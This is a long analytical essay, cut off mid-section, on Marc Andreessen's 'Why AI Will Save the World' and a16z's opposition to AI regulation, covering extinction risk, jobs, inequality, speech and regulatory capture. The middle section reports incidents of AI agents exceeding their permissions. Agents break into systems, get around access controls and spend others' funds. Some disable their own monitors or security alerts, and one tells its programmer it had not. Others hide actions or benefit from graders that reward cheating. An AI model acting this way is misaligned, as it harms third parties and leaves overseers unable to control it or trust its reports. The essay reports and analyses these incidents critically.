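# Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" and a16z's case against AI regulation

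## What does the essay argue, and what does it ask for?

*Why AI Will Save the World* is an essay of nearly 7,000 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 6 June 2023. He argues that artificial intelligence will improve almost every part of human life, that most of the dangers people attribute to it are not real, and that governments should let companies and open-source programmers build it as fast as they can. The essay appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he founded with Ben Horowitz in 2009. The firm is usually called a16z, for the first and last letters of its name and the sixteen between them. The essay is still of interest three years later because the firm went on to fight an AI safety bill in California and press for federal law that would override the states' own AI laws.

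Andreessen was a programmer before he was an investor. As a student at the University of Illinois, he led the team behind Mosaic, the first easy-to-use graphical web browser, and he later co-founded Netscape, one of the first companies to bring the web to business. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technologist who summarised the essay on his blog, thought this record was reason enough to pay attention to his views on AI. Andreessen invested early in Facebook, Pinterest, LinkedIn, Twitter and Lyft, according to Mangu-Ward's (2023) profile in the magazine Reason, *Marc Andreessen on Artificial Intelligence and the Future*. a16z backs young companies in software, cryptocurrency, biotechnology and AI. On the day the essay came out, Guzman (2023) noted in the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* that AI was core to many of the startups he invests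 in.

### The spring of 2023

The essay replies to calls to pause or stop the development of more powerful AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to pause training any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, argued in Time magazine that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, under an international agreement that states would enforce, with airstrikes on rogue data centres as a last resort.

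On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry and suggested licences for the most capable models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Altman both signed it. Andreessen's essay was published a week later.

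How much of this he had in view is partly a matter of record. He links to news reports on the pause letter and on Hinton's departure, and to Yudkowsky's article, and he takes the airstrikes as a sign of how extreme the movement had become. He never mentions Altman. But he does attack unnamed chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", and it is hard to read that phrase, three weeks after the Senate hearing, without thinking of Altman's licences. (Altman, as Guzman pointed out, had said that he too opposed regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the established firms they are meant to restrain.)

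Three weeks later, Andreessen gave two reasons for writing the essay to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery (*An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, 2023). The first was that the industry ought to explain its technology, which is complicated and matters to everybody. The second was irritation at what he called an unscientific panic about AI, which had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals. Demands for new law had reached the point where, he said, "I felt like I couldn't just let that continue." He compared his mood to April 2020, when New York ran short of protective equipment for its hospitals and asked the public for rain ponchos, an episode that provoked his earlier essay *It's Time to Build*. It also bothered him that some of the alarmed were inventors of the technology, because he thinks brilliant scientists are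 often terrible judges of the social effects of their work.

Fortune's account of Andreessen's motives draws on that same conversation. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, noted that there was little or no AI regulation at the time, only a European proposal and Altman's invitation to Congress. Andreessen was trying to head off future laws. By his own account, the essay was both an explanation and a political intervention.

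### From intelligence to utopia

Andreessen begins with the positive case for AI, arguing that it can now amplify human intelligence and so improve everything that intelligence improves. He writes that smarter people do better in almost every domain that social scientists have measured, including school results, income, health, parenting and life satisfaction. Intelligence applied over millennia has also produced science, medicine, energy and art, and by his estimate has raised the standard of living some 10,000-fold in 4,000 years.

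Andreessen therefore predicts that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor, and every adult an assistant who acts as coach, adviser and therapist. Scientists, artists, doctors and political leaders will each have an AI collaborator. He suspects that better decisions by leaders may bring the largest gains, since they affect so many other people. He expects productivity growth to accelerate and wages to rise with it, and he also predicts new medicines and a golden age for the arts. He expects fewer deaths in war because commanders with good advice will make fewer deadly mistakes. In the longer term, he foresees cures for all diseases and interstellar travel. He considers AI at least as important as electricity and the microchip, and calls its spread "a moral obligation".

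The fact that smarter people do better than their neighbours does not show that everybody would do better if everybody had the same help. Some items on Andreessen's list, such as occupational status, are places in a ranking, so they cannot rise for everybody at once. The historical half of the argument is stronger, because the gains from science and medicine did spread to people who had no hand in making them. The essay gives no date or size for any of its forecasts, so it will be hard to say that any of them has failed.

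When Thompson suggested that his guest was cautious about doom but saw no limit to the benefits, Andreessen softened his position somewhat. He said he believes in gradual improvement and expects "small tangible steps", not miracles. The essay is much less restrained. It describes a "material utopia" beyond the dreams of Adam Smith or Karl Marx, although this refers to a hypothetical case in which machines take over all existing work.

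### The panic and the five risks

Andreessen thinks AI's prospects are good, and he attributes the widespread fear of it to a moral panic, by which he means a contagious belief that some new thing will wreck society. He cites the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper alarms about new technologies, and says that electric light, cars, radio and the internet all set off similar panics. He concedes, though his critics tend to pass over this, that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. But he says panic inflates what may be a fair concern until nobody can think about it clearly. Before turning to the risks themselves, he divides the advocates of regulation into sincere believers ("Baptists") and self-interested firms ("bootleggers"), terms he takes from economists.

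The essay responds to five feared risks of AI. The first is that AI will kill us all. Andreessen rejects this because AI is code that people build and control, with no goals or will of its own, and he calls believing otherwise "a profound category error". The second is that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation. He thinks the remedy is more dangerous, since any system for restricting what AI may say will grow into censorship by a small elite. The third is mass unemployment. He replies that the amount of work is not fixed, because productivity lowers prices, which frees up spending, which creates new jobs at better wages. He also rejects the fourth, that AI will lead to inequality, because the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everyone. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and would address it by enforcing existing criminal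 law and using AI for defense.

### China

Andreessen's sixth risk, which he calls "the single greatest risk of AI", is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party regards AI as a means of authoritarian population control and intends to export that model wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money under its Belt and Road programme or supplies apps such as TikTok. He proposes the strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, "We win, they lose", which here means driving AI into the American economy and society as hard as possible.

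If his own report is right, the argument about China did more for Andreessen in Washington than any other. In July 2023 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two entirely different conversations with the same official. One was about a government that hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them. As soon as China came up, the official wanted American AI companies to succeed. Mollman (2023) described the exchange in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*. Thompson had already said that the China passage seemed likely to "resonate in Washington". The argument's success there does not make it insincere, and Andreessen also made it to Rogan's very large general audience.

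Thompson also asked how a race against China fits with open-source AI, which anyone in China can download. Andreessen replied that he assumes Chinese espionage has penetrated every American laboratory and delivers "basically nightly updates", so secrecy protects very little. He gave no evidence for this assumption. If it holds, a country whose rival sees everything within a day can stay ahead only by putting its models to use faster and more widely. That fits the essay, which is more concerned with speed of adoption than with guarding secrets. He was more accommodating about export controls on advanced chips. If they could keep China five years behind, he said, "fair enough", though he doubted that they would contain it for good.

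### The five-point plan

Andreessen closes with what he calls a simple plan. Its five points are these:

1. Big AI companies should be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", but must not achieve regulatory capture or a government-protected cartel that incorrect claims about AI risk would shield from competition.
2. Startups should have the same freedom. They should not have to face big companies that enjoy government protection, and they should get no government assistance themselves. Even where they fail, their presence keeps the big companies on their toes.
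3. Open-source AI should spread freely and compete with both. "There should be no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", because free availability helps students everywhere and puts AI within reach of people without money.
4. Governments should work with the private sector to use AI for defence in each area of potential risk, and also against wider problems such as malnutrition, disease and climate change.
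5. The private sector, the scientific establishment and governments should together drive American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance", including inside China.

Andreessen's programme is nearly libertarian towards developers, but he wants the state to act with its "full power" on defence and China, so it is less purely libertarian than readers often assume. He does not explain how a government could use that power to support American AI without helping American AI companies, some of which would be startups. He also does not define "open source". For software, the term means published code. For AI models, open weights matter more, meaning the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. He evidently means to exempt both.

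The essay omits several topics that readers might expect from a16z's later campaigns. Andreessen never mentions state law or federal preemption, which is the displacement of state law by federal law. He discusses no AI bill and doesn't say which level of government should make whatever rules there are. He argues mostly against drastic policies, a ban on AI or a licensed cartel, and doesn't mention milder measures such as safety tests or disclosure duties for developers. The nearest he comes to a general rule for legislators is saying that if someone finds a harmful use that is still legal, "we ban that use".

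### In what sense it is a16z's manifesto

Formally, the essay is not a statement of a16z's views, because a disclaimer under the text attributes them to the individual and not to the firm or its affiliates. Such notices are routine for a registered investment adviser, and a16z puts a similar one on its podcasts. But directly above the disclaimer, Andreessen describes the engineers who build AI as heroes and pledges that "My firm and I" will back as many of them as they can and "stand alongside them and their work 100%".

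The firm has also kept the essay in circulation. Ten days after publication it posted *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which Andreessen went through his case with another a16z partner. In the accompanying note, a16z promised to explain why "the free market" should decide the future of AI. It reissued the conversation in January 2026 with a more pointed summary, which called for "open markets rather than regulation" to shape AI's future. Firms don't usually republish a founder's opinions if they now find them embarrassing, so the reissue is good evidence that a16z still wants people to associate it with the essay. It is weaker evidence that the essay caused any particular a16z policy, because Andreessen could also shape those policies directly.

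### First reception

Early press coverage was mixed. The trade publication SiliconANGLE reported the day the essay was published, in *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023), that Andreessen described AI "in almost utopian terms". CNBC, in a report that Slashdot excerpted under the title *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*, said his perspective could seem "overly idealistic" and noted that he was investing in AI startups to make money. In Fortune, Gordon (2023) noted in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* that the essay's passage on censorship gave no specific example of an AI system that had gone too far in restricting speech.

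Others liked the essay very much. Steven Sidley, a professor at the University of Johannesburg who calls himself "a bit of a fanboy", wrote in Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die* that it was "refreshing and convincing" after months of gloom. He found the section on inequality a little less persuasive than the rest, and wondered why Andreessen saw China as the great danger rather than Russia or the largest corporations. Thompson told readers he generally agreed with Andreessen and had pushed back mainly to draw him out.

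The angrier replies attacked Andreessen's motives. The technology blog Disconnect remarked sarcastically that the one man readers could trust was apparently the one whose AI companies stood to gain in value. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay line by line, made the same complaint more forcefully, because Andreessen had told readers to discount safety researchers' warnings on the ground that they are paid to give them. By that standard, readers should also discount a venture capitalist's optimism. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he describes the tutor, but merely code, no more alive than a toaster, when he describes the threat. Still, Jacobs thought the pages on employment engaged with their question, sometimes effectively, and he asked for more like them.

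## How well do the essay's answers to the five risks hold up?

Andreessen accepts only one of the five risks as real, misuse by bad people, and he is most scornful of the extinction risk. His answer on extinction has also held up worst, because it relies on a description of AI that doesn't fit the systems of 2026. His answer on jobs is much better argued, though it depends on an assumption that AI may make false.

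### Goals without life

Andreessen's main argument that AI won't cause human extinction is that it is code that people control, not a living thing, and so has no goals. He expanded on this in the Stratechery interview, saying that four billion years of natural selection have left every human being "wired for combat", whereas engineers make AI as a tool and "it has what we design into it". He thinks people who fear AI are wrongly assuming that a machine has an animal's temperament.

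The venture capital firm Point Nine, which also invests in AI startups, agreed with everything Andreessen wrote about the benefits. But in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, it complained that his only argument about the risk itself was that AI is not alive, and that the rest was ad hominem. This is slightly unfair, since he also argues that nobody can test the theory, but his answer does rest mostly on the claim that AI is not alive.

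The claim confuses two senses of "goal". A goal can be something one desires, or it can be an outcome that a system's choices reliably bring about despite obstacles. A chess program is not alive and feels nothing about winning, but it has a goal in the second sense, because it picks moves that lead towards checkmate and finds another route if its opponent blocks one. The argument for extinction risk requires only the second sense.

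Developers also do not simply write a model's goals into it. Nate Soares, who has worked on AI risk for many years, explained in an interview with Mounk that when ordinary software misbehaves, its makers can trace the fault to code they wrote. A modern AI model, he said, is "grown" by a training algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and no programmer chose their combined effect. Training can also have unintended effects. The OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers trained models on narrow unethical tasks, and the models went on to advocate human enslavement in unrelated conversations.

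Andreessen is right that AI has no evolved instinct for conquest, but it could come to resist people in at least two other ways. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks models can absorb drives such as self-preservation from their training data, because they learn by imitating human beings, who did evolve. His view is reported in *AI can lie, hack and blackmail*, a summary of an interview with him by the Mexican university UDLAP. An AI could also resist people without having learned to from human examples. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running and has plenty of computing power, so a capable planner has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goal is.

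Andreessen's argument still has some merit, because intelligence does not by itself bring greed or aggression. Bengio has built a research programme on that idea. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could act as a guardrail on systems that do. But he offers it as an alternative to the agents that companies are building, which take an objective from a user and pursue it over many steps.

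Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who shares much of Andreessen's distrust of regulation, objected to the word "controlled". In *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023), he called it obviously false that people completely control whatever they build, and thought a hacker ought to know this. The engineers who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown. Jacobs gave a smaller example from AI, noting that nobody designed chatbots to invent court rulings and insist they were real. Neither case involves a machine with aims of its own, so neither does much to show that AI could cause extinction, but both are evidence that building something doesn't guarantee control of it.

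### Too clever for paperclips

In the Stratechery interview, Thompson asked Andreessen about the best-known thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI whose only goal is making paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Andreessen thinks the story contradicts itself, because the machine has to be brilliant enough to evade every control, make its own chips and manipulate its makers, yet too stupid to see that paperclips are not the only thing that matters.

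The reply is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in work that Andreessen has read and regards as science fiction. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at working out how to bring about a given result. A system with that skill can work out that its plan will fail, or that its designers meant something else, but the skill alone won't lead it to conclude that paperclips are not worth having. If the machine learns that its designers would be horrified, it has a reason to stop if it aims to please them, but if it aims to make paperclips, it has learned only that they may try to switch it off. People likewise know that sexual desire evolved because it produces children, and they use contraception anyway.

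Andreessen said that anyone could refute the orthogonality thesis with a chatbot, because language models are very good at moral reasoning. But arguing a moral case well is an ability, and the thesis is about how a system uses its abilities. Thompson also pointed out that Andreessen relies on a kind of orthogonality himself, since he expects enormous intelligence with no will. Andreessen responded by comparing the doomers' thesis to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, which did not really address Thompson's point.

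The thesis implies that a paperclip-like goal is possible, but not that it is likely. A model that learns from human writing may well pick up human concerns along with human skills. Andreessen's point about moral reasoning is some evidence for that, but not proof.

### A cult and a test

Andreessen also calls the fear of extinction unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone. These are fair questions, because nobody can test extinction directly, and a theory that fits every observation short of extinction is a poor guide to policy. But researchers can test parts of the theory, such as whether AI systems deceive their users, exceed their permissions or interfere with attempts to monitor them. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several such worries were "only theoretical until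 this year".

Andreessen moves from the lack of a test to the psychology of the people who are worried. He says that AI risk has become a cult and that it fits an encyclopaedia definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation that only a devout few will avert or survive. He put this more carefully to Thompson, saying that the movement began with hopes of a technological utopia and that later writers kept the sweeping transformation but turned it into a disaster. This may be partly true as history, but it has no bearing on whether the belief is correct, since people can come to a true belief for bad reasons. Jacobs is the most telling critic here because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everybody, yet he still thought that Andreessen had promised to consider the question on its merits and then called people names. The charge of extremism works better against Yudkowsky's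 proposal for airstrikes, because anyone who proposes such drastic measures needs very good evidence.

Thompson then applied the demand for a test to Andreessen himself, asking in the Stratechery interview what finding would change his mind. Andreessen replied, "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" The part about an emperor is a joke, but anyone can check whether AI systems seize control of computers.

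In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it the first known autonomous AI cyberattack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were taking part in an internal test of their hacking skills, according to the newsletter Platformer, and they coordinated the attack among themselves. OpenAI then opened a public page of such incidents, which listed 19 by mid-October. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes one in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website by getting around access controls that had initially blocked it. The model questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was "ethical", but carried on. Moral reasoning also failed to stop another model, which paid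 for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Two incidents from October bear more directly on control. One agent switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team on the basis of an old instruction not to send messages. Another removed its own monitor while copying the design of a different program, then told the programmer it had not. ABC News reported that OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) added that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring turned off.

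The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), David Krueger, founder of the group Evitable, listed three cases from successive weeks. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she repeatedly told it to stop, and a Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency in secret. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a larger collection by the research group METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its remit and took steps to hide something.

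On a literal reading, then, the result of the serious half of Andreessen's test contradicts him. Agents have taken control of computers that nobody gave them, but they did so while pursuing tasks that people had set. These accounts show no sign of a lasting ambition, hostility to human beings, or an ability to survive a determined attempt to shut them down. Bengio suspects a fault in training. If the program that scores an agent's work fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the agent cheats more. Engineers can correct such faults, and OpenAI told Forlini that it had cut models off from the live internet during training and improved its grading. Andreessen has always said that people make technology safe in this way, by building it, testing it and containing the risks that turn up.

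That method depends on noticing the errors. OpenAI discovered most of the incidents months after they happened. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's answers as correct, and in another case the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports. With today's agents, errors discovered late are embarrassing and sometimes illegal. The argument for extinction risk concerns far more capable systems, where there might be no chance to correct a mistake. The incidents don't show how likely extinction is, but they do remove Andreessen's reason for thinking it impossible.

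### Crime and defence

Andreessen proposes to address misuse with existing criminal law and defensive AI. He wants governments to use defensive AI for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists. To counter fake videos, he suggests cryptographic signatures that let people prove a recording is real.

Andreessen wrote that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that wasn't already illegal. The law had at least one gap in June 2023, because no federal criminal statute specifically covered publishing sexual deepfakes of real adults without their consent, although several states had laws. The Take It Down Act closed that gap in May 2025. This followed the approach Andreessen had proposed for such cases ("we ban that use"), but the ban took about two years, and many people were harmed in the meantime.

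Prosecuting someone after an engineered pandemic does nothing for the victims, and the prospect of prison will not deter an attacker who expects to die. This is why governments control who may have explosives and dangerous pathogens instead of relying only on laws against murder. Andreessen answers that AI, unlike plutonium, is "math and code", and that only a totalitarian state could keep it from people. He is right about small models, which run on a laptop. But training the most capable models takes enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford, and a government can find those without totalitarian control. His point is much stronger once a developer has published a model's weights.

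OpenAI's incidents fit badly into Andreessen's scheme for a different reason. Breaking into a government website is a crime, but a conviction generally requires a person who meant to do it, and here no human did. "Bad people doing bad things" leaves out harm that an agent causes while doing a task for someone with good intentions.

Defensive AI has done rather well. In July 2025 Google said its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew about and were preparing to exploit. At a contest that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished the following month, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and patched 43 of them. Attackers have made progress too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against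 about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The Hugging Face attack eight months later had no human attacker.

A defender has to find the software flaw, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and get everybody to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. The delay is worse in biology, because even a vaccine developed quickly takes months to test and manufacture. Andreessen's remedy is therefore good but needs time to work, and rules that slow attackers would help provide that time. He treats such rules as an alternative to defence, but a government could sensibly want both.

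### Jobs

Andreessen is right to reject the belief in a fixed amount of work, which economists call the "lump of labour" fallacy. He expects wages to rise along with the number of jobs, because employers compete for workers whom technology has made more productive. He writes that by late 2019, after two decades of warnings about outsourcing and robots, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. Jacobs objected only that technology destroys particular jobs and that the new ones may be less satisfying.

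The argument assumes that people will fill the new jobs. This was a safe assumption with the power loom, which could weave but not keep accounts or nurse the sick. An AI that could do any kind of work could do the new jobs too, and its price would then put a ceiling on wages. If a machine does an hour's worth of human work for $2, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $2 for it, and the ceiling drops as computing gets cheaper. This objection doesn't assume a fixed amount of work, because even if demand grew forever, the machines could meet all of it.

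Andreessen considers this case. He says that if machines took over all existing labour, prices would fall almost to zero, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI to meet an explosion of new demand. If AI took those jobs as well, he says, the cycle would repeat. But this assumes that employers would keep hiring people, which is the point in dispute. Workers without wages would also need other income, from shares or the state, to buy even cheap goods, and land would not become cheap. He could have made a better defence from comparative advantage. As long as computing power is scarce, it makes economic sense to use AI where its lead over people is greatest and leave the rest to them. That would keep people in work, though not necessarily at good wages.

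So far the evidence supports Andreessen more than those who predicted mass unemployment. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT was released. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. They also found that workers saved about 3 percent of their time on average but that very little of the gain reached their pay, which counts against Andreessen's expectation that competition between employers will pass such gains on to workers.

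AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The drop was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, and was much less visible where AI helps them do the tasks better. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic, may account for part of it. All three studies also rest on data from 2025 or earlier, so they measure the effects of chatbots much more than those of agents that can carry out a whole assignment. They support Andreessen's view of technology up to now but cannot test his claim that it "never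 will" destroy jobs.

### Inequality

Andreessen expects customers to capture most of the value of AI because its owners have every reason to sell it to everybody. He links to a summary of research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in the American economy had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. Free chatbots fit this pattern. But people can have access to a product without receiving a share of the income from it. Andreessen's own example is Elon Musk, who sold cars to a mass market and, as Andreessen mentions with approval, became the richest man in the world. If AI replaces most labour, income will go to whoever owns the machines, and access to a free chatbot will not make up for lost wages. His answer on inequality therefore depends on whether he is right about jobs.

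### Speech and "alignment"

In the essay's section on social harm, Andreessen bases his warning about censorship on the history of social media, though he accepts that any platform will restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. He thinks "AI alignment" is now another name for policing speech, and that people worried about hateful or false content have partly taken over the movement from those worried about extinction.

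The essay is wrong about what "alignment" means. By the mid-2010s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others were using "value alignment" to mean the problem of getting a machine to pursue the aims its designers intend. One of the pages Andreessen links to for the phrase belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Jacobs also doubted that the people who fear AI are the ones who want speech codes, and offered Yudkowsky as an obvious counterexample. He added that the section never says whether AI will harm society. The confusion matters for policy because a reader who takes alignment to mean censorship will see no reason to want more of it. Yet when the agents switched off their monitors, that was an alignment failure that had nothing to do with speech.

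Andreessen's fear of biased AI has more evidence behind it now than it did in 2023. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people, after attempts to make it show more diversity had produced black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. By that December Andreessen was saying that the AI companies were "born as censorship machines", and that political control of AI was at least a thousand times more dangerous than control of social media (reported in UnHerd, 2024). The danger also comes from people other than those he has in mind. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions, whatever their politics, can influence millions of conversations, and a free market does not by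 itself prevent this.

### Science and schools

Andreessen's forecast that AI would speed up science and medicine already looked good within two years. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969. The following month *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine had discovered with generative AI. The trial was small, with 71 patients, but those on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some.

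The evidence on AI tutors is more mixed. Gregory Kestin and colleagues, in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class on the same material. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), gave Turkish high-school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. The students solved many more practice problems but then did 17 percent worse than their classmates on an exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm.

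## Does AI regulation serve the big AI companies, as the essay says?

AI regulation can serve the big AI companies, but SB 1047, the California safety bill that a16z fought in 2024, is a poor example. Most of the largest developers opposed it, and its requirements would have applied to them and almost no one else. Andreessen's general warning about regulatory capture is stronger because it draws on a well-established idea in economics.

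### Yandle's bootleggers

The idea comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he published it in 1983. Yandle had once assumed that regulators wrote expensive rules because they didn't understand economics. In 1976 he took a government job reviewing proposed rules, ready to teach them. He found that many already knew quite a bit of economics, and that some regulated companies were afraid he might get rid of the rules.

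Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them because their legal competitors close for the day. Politicians get a respectable public reason for a law that also pleases people with money, and officials get a simple rule to enforce.

Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its aim. They want to reduce competition rather than drinking, so they would not support a ban on Sunday consumption. He listed some signs that bootleggers have shaped a rule, such as stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, or a requirement to use a particular technology instead of achieving a result. His favourite case was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers in every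 new coal-fired power station, even one that burned clean coal. Environmentalists and eastern producers of dirty coal both liked the rule.

The theory explains how rules get passed, but it doesn't imply that a rule is bad whenever somebody profits from it. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, came to support international limits on them in 1986, when it had reason to expect to profit from selling substitutes. The resulting treaty was still a success, and the ozone layer is recovering.

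### Andreessen's version

Andreessen was writing about regulatory capture long before ChatGPT. In December 2014 Utah tried to stop Zenefits, a startup that gave away personnel software and earned commissions on health insurance, and in which a16z was a major investor. Andreessen (2014), in *How 'Regulatory Capture' Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers*, called this a classic case of "penalizing consumers to benefit incumbents". He had a point, since established brokers stood to lose business, and Utah changed its law the following year. But Zenefits's founder resigned in 2016 because the company had failed to keep unlicensed staff from selling insurance, which insurance regulators exist partly to prevent.

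Andreessen's essay for a16z divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear AI, and "bootleggers", chief executives who want protection from startups and open source. A month after publishing it, he said on a podcast that big companies wanted rules demanding "fleets of lawyers". Confino (2023) asked which companies he meant, but a16z's spokesperson declined to give examples, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*. Confino also pointed out that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, one of the biggest.

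Andreessen also counts paid safety researchers as probable bootleggers, which stretches the theory. Yandle's bootlegger gains because a law hampers his competitors, whereas a researcher's salary depends on somebody taking the danger seriously, with or without a law. The salary may still bias the researcher, but people also choose jobs because of what they already believe.

The same suspicion applies to a16z, as early critics of the essay said, because a firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers stands to gain from light regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, applies the theory to deregulation as well as regulation. Andreessen concedes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". His best argument, which doesn't depend on motives, is that even when the Baptists are sincere and right about the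 danger, companies with money and lawyers will shape the resulting law, and the public will get a cartel instead of safety.

### The banks after 2008

Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He says the big banks co-opted it, and the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 are now "much, much larger". This is true in dollars. The combined assets of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo rose from about $7.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to about $11 trillion at the end of 2022. But the American economy grew by about three quarters over the same period, so the four banks shrank relative to the economy.

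Small banks did fare badly. The number of insured banks fell from about 7,700 at the end of 2010 to about 4,700 at the end of 2022, mostly through mergers. But the number had been falling since the mid-1980s, when it was about 18,000, and the annual rate of decline rose only from about 3 percent to about 4. Regulation may explain more of the near-disappearance of new banks, but two Federal Reserve economists, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimated in 2014 that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three quarters of that drop without any change in the rules.

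Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on small banks than on large ones. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, said in 2015 that regulation and technology had raised the barriers to entry in his business. So Dodd-Frank probably did some of the harm Andreessen describes, though much less than he implies. Banks have also profited from looser rules. Silicon Valley Bank lobbied for relief from the act's stricter supervision, got it in 2018, and collapsed three months before the essay came out.

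### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 is a better test because it was about AI and a16z objected to it clause by clause. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also applied to a company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million.

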